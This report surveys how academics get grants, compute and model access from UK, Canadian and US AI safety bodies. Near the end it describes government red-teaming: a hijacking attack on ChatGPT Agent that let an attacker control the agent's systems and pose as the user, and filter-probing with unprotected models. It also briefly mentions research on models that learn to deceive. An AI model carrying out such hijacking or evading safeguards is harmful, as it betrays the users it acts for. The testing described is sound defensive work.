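In the second project, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives to AI. They are studying how a system's behaviour adapts to its users over time, and what happens when its designers choose what it remembers and forgets. Economists have had little reason to study the second question, because no one can design a human employee's memory.

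Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford lead the third. Training adjusts a model's parameters until it performs well, but many different sets of parameters may perform equally well, and developers can't easily predict which one they will get. Silverstein and Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. If it works on large models, developers might be able to steer training away from less safe sets of parameters.

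None of these projects clearly depends on special access to a company's model. The economists mainly need time to work out the theory, while the LawZero and Stanford teams need compute to train their own models.

### The second round

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute expected to open a second round that summer, and in *Our priority research areas* it told researchers to check back for updates. By August it described a similar program in 2026 as unlikely, but expected to run other grants for academics.

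The institute did not give a reason. The £120 million announced in October could pay for another round, but the Treasury did not mention grants when it described the money's purpose. Some of the first projects will end before their teams can apply for similar funding, so teams on the shortest grants may have to break up.

### Canada's four projects

Canada was one of the original funders. Its institute offered up to C$1 million through CIFAR specifically for Canadian research (Davidson, 2025, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*). In effect, Canada pays for its own researchers, and in return they get the program's computing and the UK institute's advice. It is unclear whether CIFAR or the British-led board had the final say on which Canadians won funding.

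CIFAR announced four projects on 19 February 2026. Three of the leaders are Canada CIFAR AI Chairs; the exception is Yonatan Kahn. Brooks describes the projects as follows:

- **Zhijing Jin** (University of Toronto and Vector) is using game theory to study groups of AI agents that work together without supervision. Jin hopes to prove limits on how badly they can behave. Such a proof holds only if the real agents fit its assumptions.
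- **Linglong Kong** (University of Alberta and Amii) is studying models that develop bad habits after release, such as deceiving people. The question is whether developers can reliably correct a model with a small amount of further training or need more fundamental safeguards.
- **Yonatan Kahn** (University of Toronto) is training models on simulated data from particle physics. Researchers know exactly which rules produced these data, so they can check whether a model has learned the rules. They can't do this with text from the web.
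- **Bei Jiang** (University of Alberta and Amii) is looking for better ways to estimate very rare failures, using statistical methods that few people have applied to language models.

Jiang's problem matters because showing that failures are rare takes many attempts. If a model fails in a fraction *p* of attempts, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs about 3/*p* attempts without a failure. For a rate of one in a million, that means three million attempts. At two cents each, they would cost C$60,000, more than a third of the grant, and the tester would have to repeat them for every new model. Statistical methods for rare events can reduce the number of attempts, for example by testing more often where failures are likely and then correcting for this in the estimate.

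At C$165,000 each, the four projects cost C$660,000 in the first year, and would cost C$1.32 million in total if CIFAR extended them all for a second year. Neither sum matches the C$1 million in CIFAR's announcement.

The most likely explanation is that C$1 million is a ceiling. After the first year, C$340,000 remains, enough to extend two of the four projects at the full rate and bring the total to C$990,000. CIFAR could also extend all four at about half the rate, or at the full rate if it found another C$320,000. It had announced no extensions by early December 2026. If the projects started when they were announced, they had about two months of their first year left at that point.

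The Canadian grants are small for the program. At C$1.85 to the pound, C$165,000 is about £89,000, a fifth of the £450,000 average. Canada's total contribution is about 2% of the £27 million. LawZero is not one of the four, so at least one other Canadian team evidently won a grant without CIFAR's money.

### Researchers in Japan, Singapore and South Korea

No government body from Japan, Singapore or South Korea helps fund the Alignment Project, so it has no money reserved for researchers there. Researchers in those countries could still apply on the same terms as everyone else. A professor at the University of Tokyo or KAIST could have asked for up to £1 million without involving their country's safety institute.

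The UK government did not name the eight winning countries in its announcement, and the three projects the institute highlighted are in Canada and the United States. The smaller institutes could join as Canada did fairly cheaply. A contribution the size of Canada's, about £540,000, would be roughly S$920,000 at S$1.70 to the pound, less than the maximum for one project in the Digital Trust Centre's 2024 call. It could fund several teams, which would receive compute and advice that their own institute may not be able to provide.

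### The institute's other grants

The UK institute ran two smaller programs before the Alignment Project. The first, Systemic Safety Grants, funded research on how AI could disrupt the systems people depend on, such as hospitals, banks and electricity grids. Two other public funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, helped run it. C2D3's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, a notice from a University of Cambridge data science centre, describes 12-month grants of £200,000, plus computing for projects that needed it.

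The second, the Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025 to universities and nonprofits around the world. Its subjects included cyberattacks, the misuse of AI and ways to keep people in control of very capable systems. The fund had £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. That would pay for 25 projects at the maximum grant. Applications closed on 1 August 2025, according to the notice on Contracts Finder (2025), two days after the Alignment Project opened.

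| Program | Grant size | Total | Projects | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | £200,000 | About £4 million | 20 | Where needed |
| Challenge Fund | £50,000 to £200,000 | £5 million | At least 25 if the fund spent it all | Case by case |
| Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1 million | £27 million | 60 | Cloud computing and API credits |

The AI Security Institute encouraged applicants rejected by the two smaller programs to try the Alignment Project. By late 2026 all three had closed to new applicants. The institute's *Grants* says that the Challenge Fund is meant to connect the institute with academics, that grant holders work with its experts, and that the institute may use their research when it tests models.

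### Partnerships, secondments and software

Academics can also join the institute, whose staff include former senior people from the University of Oxford, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An academic on secondment (a temporary loan from a university) would presumably have the same access to models as other staff, but would lose it on returning to the university. It is unclear how many academics have done this.

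The institute's researchers also publish in academic journals, and their large experiments on how chatbots persuade people appeared in *Science*. Other researchers can build on the results, such as Semra Sevi and Can Mekik, who study a closely related question in their CIFAR project in Toronto.

The institute's most useful offering for researchers without a grant is probably Inspect, its free, open-source evaluation software. A researcher can write a test once and run it on many models, either through a company's API or, for open-weight models, on a local computer. The Vector Institute in Toronto helped build a public collection of ready-made tests for Inspect. As with J-AISI's tool, users must arrange their own access to the models.

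### Credits and compute for grant holders

The Alignment Project offers its grant holders cloud computing and API credits. AWS promised up to £5 million in cloud credits, or about £83,000 for each of the 60 projects if divided equally. At the GPU price used earlier for CIFAR's grants, C$4 (about £2.16) an hour, £83,000 would pay for eight GPUs for more than six months. A year's compute allowance under a full second-round Catalyst grant would pay for eight GPUs for 18 days. Amazon's own prices may be higher. The institute also gives out credits according to need, so some teams will get far more than others.

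Teams can also ask for dedicated hardware if their work raises security or safety concerns. This lets them fine-tune a large open-weight model or inspect its activations, which few university laboratories could afford to do for long.

API credits only make ordinary access to models cheaper. The institute's guidance for applicants does not mention access to pre-release models, versions with reduced safeguards, the parameters of closed models or internal company documents.

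### Access that stays with the institute's staff

The institute itself has much deeper access. It tests the most powerful models before their release, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Developers have also shown it details of their safety filters, and it has a new research agreement with Google DeepMind. In its recruitment material, the institute promises staff "priority access to top models". It makes no such promise to grant holders, and there is no public evidence that it has shared any of this access with academics.

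The institute may not be free to share its access with academics, because developers can attach conditions to access that they give voluntarily. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of legal powers over model access among the gaps in British safeguards (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). Giving the institute such powers would benefit academics only if the law also let it share access with them.

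The Alignment Project would be a natural place to start without a new law, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft already belong to it. Each could offer a few grant holders a version of a model with reduced safeguards, under the institute's supervision. The known contributions so far are money and computing. OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised up to £200 million in credits to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, more than seven times the value of the whole Alignment Project. But that lab will use AI to detect biological threats, and credits alone would not let its scientists see how the models work.

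Grant holders may benefit indirectly from the institute's access to models. Sponsors usually speak with their teams every month, and a sponsor who has tested unreleased models can steer a team away from a problem that newer models no longer have, without revealing anything confidential. A team could also design a test and have the institute's staff run it on a model before release. The Challenge Fund's terms allow something like this, but they do not guarantee that the researchers would see the results or could publish them.

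Researchers can instead study open-weight models. In the institute's tests of hacking ability, leading open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. With enough donated compute, a grant holder can therefore study the internals of a model that is only a few months behind the best closed ones, at least in hacking ability.

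## The American consortium, developer agreements and research funding

Like the UK institute, the US centre tests commercial models before release, but it does not appear to run a grant program comparable to the Alignment Project. University researchers can work with NIST, the centre's parent agency, through a consortium that has brought together more than 280 organizations. These researchers mostly go to other federal bodies for money and computing.

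### Three names in three years

The US AI Safety Institute opened within NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Under President Trump, the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in mid-2025, almost a year before NIST renamed the consortium, as MeriTalk reported. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, made the centre the AI industry's main contact in the government for testing and joint research. The centre kept testing models for risks to national security after the renaming.

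By October 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The wording probably comes from the 29 September executive order "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". NASA is changing its vocabulary because of the same order, according to Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024, updated November 2026).

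The centre still consults the public. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asks for comments by 22 February on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the help a model gives people beyond what they already know. Professors can comment on such drafts without joining the consortium.

Control of the centre may be moving to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that in October the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials there. They would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. Academics could lose some influence if decisions move away from NIST, which routinely publishes drafts and asks for comments.

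NIST does not appear to publish a separate budget or staff count for the centre. Foreign estimates of its staff range from 34 (South Korean) to about 60 (Japanese), and the South Korean figure for its budget is 23.2 billion won, or roughly US$16 million.

The centre also has a weaker legal basis than South Korea's institute. In June 2026 the House of Representatives' science committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would put the centre into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if the bill passes, Congress has to provide the money separately.

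### Joining the consortium

NIST announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium in November 2023, and the consortium began work in January 2024. Its first members included Amazon, Anthropic and Apple, but also American University's business school, the evaluator Apollo Research and a technology institute run by the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of trade unions (NIST, 2024).

On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and invited new members. NIST kept some of the earlier work but added promoting American AI technology to the group's aims. FedScoop described the change as part of a wider shift in approach under Trump.

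An organization applies by sending a letter of interest describing the expertise, products, data or models it can contribute. NIST screens the applicants and accepts qualified ones in the order they apply, so there is no competition between research proposals. New members sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract for joint research with a federal agency. Existing members don't have to reapply but must sign an amendment.

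NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* sets out several rules that affect universities:

- Professors cannot join as individuals. Their university has to sign.
- The agreement must name everyone who contributes, including people who help only informally or for a short time. New team members have to wait until NIST returns a signed amendment, which is awkward for a laboratory whose students change every year.
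- Members may describe their participation publicly only in one approved paragraph. They must send opinion articles and similar pieces to NIST for clearance.
- Organizations outside the United States may apply, so a university in Toronto, Tokyo, Singapore or Seoul could join without going through its own country's safety institute.

It is unclear whether the clearance rule covers research papers. A university should settle this before signing, especially if its researchers expect to criticize a federal agency or another member.

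There is no public evidence that NIST pays members for their work. The consortium is also not an obvious route to commercial models. Companies may contribute models, but according to the approved paragraph, NIST "does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium". There is no documented case of a company giving a university member a closed model through the consortium.

### What the consortium has produced

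NIST founded the consortium to develop guidelines and standards for measuring AI. When it relaunched the group, it did not point to any finished test, dataset or guide from the first two years. Members may have contributed to NIST documents that do not credit them, but it is hard to tell what the universities added.

NIST expected the work to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which suggests that it had slowed or stopped. It planned six task groups:

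| Task group | Planned work |
|---|---|
| Testing, evaluation, verification and validation | Early drafts of standards for checking whether an AI system is fit for its purpose |
| Annotation for risks and validity | Tools for a NIST program that assesses the effects of AI |
| Evaluation and measurement methods | A list of the main gaps and open questions in AI testing |
| Bias and limitations of generative AI | Work with the intelligence agencies' research body, IARPA, on misinformation, data leaks, faulty reasoning and attacks |
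| Documentation cards | Standard templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests |
| Chemical and biological security | Exchange of testing methods, restarted from the old consortium |

Academics can help with most of this work without special access to a model. The last group could benefit from model versions with reduced safeguards, but NIST has promised to share "insights" on testing, not models. By early December there was no public evidence of results from any of the six groups.

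An organization can also sign its own research agreement, as the data and testing company Scale AI did in February 2025. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale published the partnership's first benchmark, DualChem, 20 months later. Its 600 questions cover chemistry that people could use for good or harm. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

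Scale tested about 30 advanced models. They were typically correct about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%. Models usually answered a question even when they identified a possible harmful use for it. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

Scale is keeping the test data private so developers cannot train their models on it. This makes future scores more trustworthy, but it also prevents academics from checking whether the questions are good or whether the experts judged the risks sensibly. A few independent reviewers under a confidentiality agreement could check both without exposing the questions.

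### The agreements with developers

The centre's access to models comes from separate agreements with their developers. It announced the first two, memorandums with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* states that they would give the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute and the companies also planned to study ways to test for risks and reduce them, and the institute would work with its British counterpart to suggest improvements.

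Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that the centre and its earlier partners had renegotiated their agreements to match the new administration's priorities. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

Developers often give the centre versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other parts of the government may take part in the tests, and they also give feedback through a task force of national security specialists from several agencies. Some of the tests can happen in classified facilities.

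NIST does not appear to have published the agreements in full. Its announcements mention testers from across the government but no academics. There is no public evidence of a clause letting the centre share a model with a university. Classified testing would make sharing even harder, since a researcher would need a security clearance and might not be able to publish.

As at the UK institute, a professor on secondment could presumably use the models, but only while working there.

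### What access made possible in 2025

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic reported what government testers had done with this access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the American team's test of ChatGPT Agent, which uses websites and other software on a person's behalf. Early access helped the team understand how the system was built, and the team later attacked the released version.

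The testers found two previously unknown security flaws and combined them with a method for hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time, although the testers had at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using in that session and posed as the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

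The attack worked on the released product, so a university team with the same mix of skills might have found it too. Early access probably saved time, and cooperation with OpenAI removed the risk that the company would suspend the testers' accounts.

Tests of a company's safety filters depend more heavily on special access. When a public chatbot blocks a dangerous request, an outside researcher often can't tell whether the model refused, a separate filter stopped the answer, or the request almost got through. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains how the company helped the American and British testers answer these questions. It gave them:

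- versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then see which protections stopped it;
- the filters' scores, which showed how each change to a prompt affected the chance of detection;
- prototypes of new filters, along with documents on their design and known weaknesses.

The testers found several kinds of weakness. One discovery led Anthropic to redesign part of its safeguards, because fixing only that attack would have left similar attacks possible. The company and the testers were in contact every day during the most intensive periods.

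OpenAI gave the UK institute similar access for tests of its safeguards against biological misuse. The British team could also read the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and OpenAI turned off its system for banning accounts. The team submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses and, by the end, thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. OpenAI does not describe giving the American team this deeper access.

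Nearly all of these details come from the companies whose products the institutes tested. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) is a short statement that refers readers to the companies' posts. The companies had an incentive to describe problems they had already fixed, and outsiders can't tell whether the testers found others.

The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, argues more broadly in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that claims about AI safety rest entirely on companies' own tests or on testers the companies choose. "Entirely" is too strong, given the centre's 40 or more evaluations. But NIST's May announcement gave the number of tests without their results, so academics cannot use most of them to check companies' claims.

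The centre publishes some results with its British partner. UK AISI lists a joint assessment that found Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models in hacking ability.

### The 2026 executive order

In June 2026 Trump signed an order that added a second system of government testing. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) rejects "overly burdensome regulation", and the tests are voluntary. National security officials will design classified benchmarks for hacking ability. If a model passes a secret threshold, the government will ask the developer for up to 30 days of access before the developer releases the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

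The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) identifies two weaknesses in this system. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The order also has no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

The Federation wants federally funded research centres to check the assessments. Two of its candidates, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, belong to universities. They already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. Using these centres would bring in independent specialists, but it would take more time and money, and the specialists probably could not publish much of what they learned. Ordinary university departments would gain more from the Federation's other proposal, that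 NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, because they could at least see whether they might qualify.

The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### Grants, models and computing from other bodies

American university researchers more usually get public money from the National Science Foundation (NSF). NSF's *Super Intelligence* describes the agency as a major federal funder of AI research. Most of that research is not about safety, but Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a program NSF ran with the funder Open Philanthropy, awarded US$10.9 million in 2023 for research on the safety of systems that learn from data.

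NIST also pays for some university research. In 2024 it awarded US$6 million to Carnegie Mellon University for a cooperative research centre on testing and measuring AI. Its newer Centers for AI in Manufacturing and Critical Infrastructure have a more industrial purpose. NIST is using them for its part in the Genesis Mission, a national program to speed up innovation with AI (NIST, 2026).

NSF also gave US$9 million to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service based at Northeastern University in Boston that runs large open-weight models so that other researchers can study how they work. Researchers submit a short program that reads or changes a model's activations, and the service returns the results. Llama 3.1 405B, the open-weight model that the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested together in 2024, needs about 810 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, so holding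 it takes eleven 80-gigabyte GPUs. The service lets a laboratory study a model of that size without owning the GPUs.

The National AI Research Resource, which NSF began as a pilot in January 2024, gives researchers computing time from federal agencies and companies. It is the clearest example of an American public program offering academics access to closed models. At the launch, OpenAI promised up to US$1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and the social effects of AI. Anthropic offered ten researchers API access to Claude, but for work on climate change.

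If 50 projects had shared OpenAI's credits equally, each would have received US$20,000, enough for a million short exchanges with a model at two US cents each. The credits did not give access to unreleased models, versions with reduced safeguards or the parameters of closed models.

| Route | Closed models | Open-weight models | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Consortium | Members may contribute them, but no documented case of academics receiving one | Members may contribute them | None announced |
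| NSF research grants | Only what researchers can buy | Researchers download their own | A grant can pay for it |
| National Deep Inference Fabric | No | Yes, including their activations | Yes, for experiments on the models it hosts |
| National AI Research Resource pilot | API access from some companies at launch | Researchers can run them on its computers | Yes |
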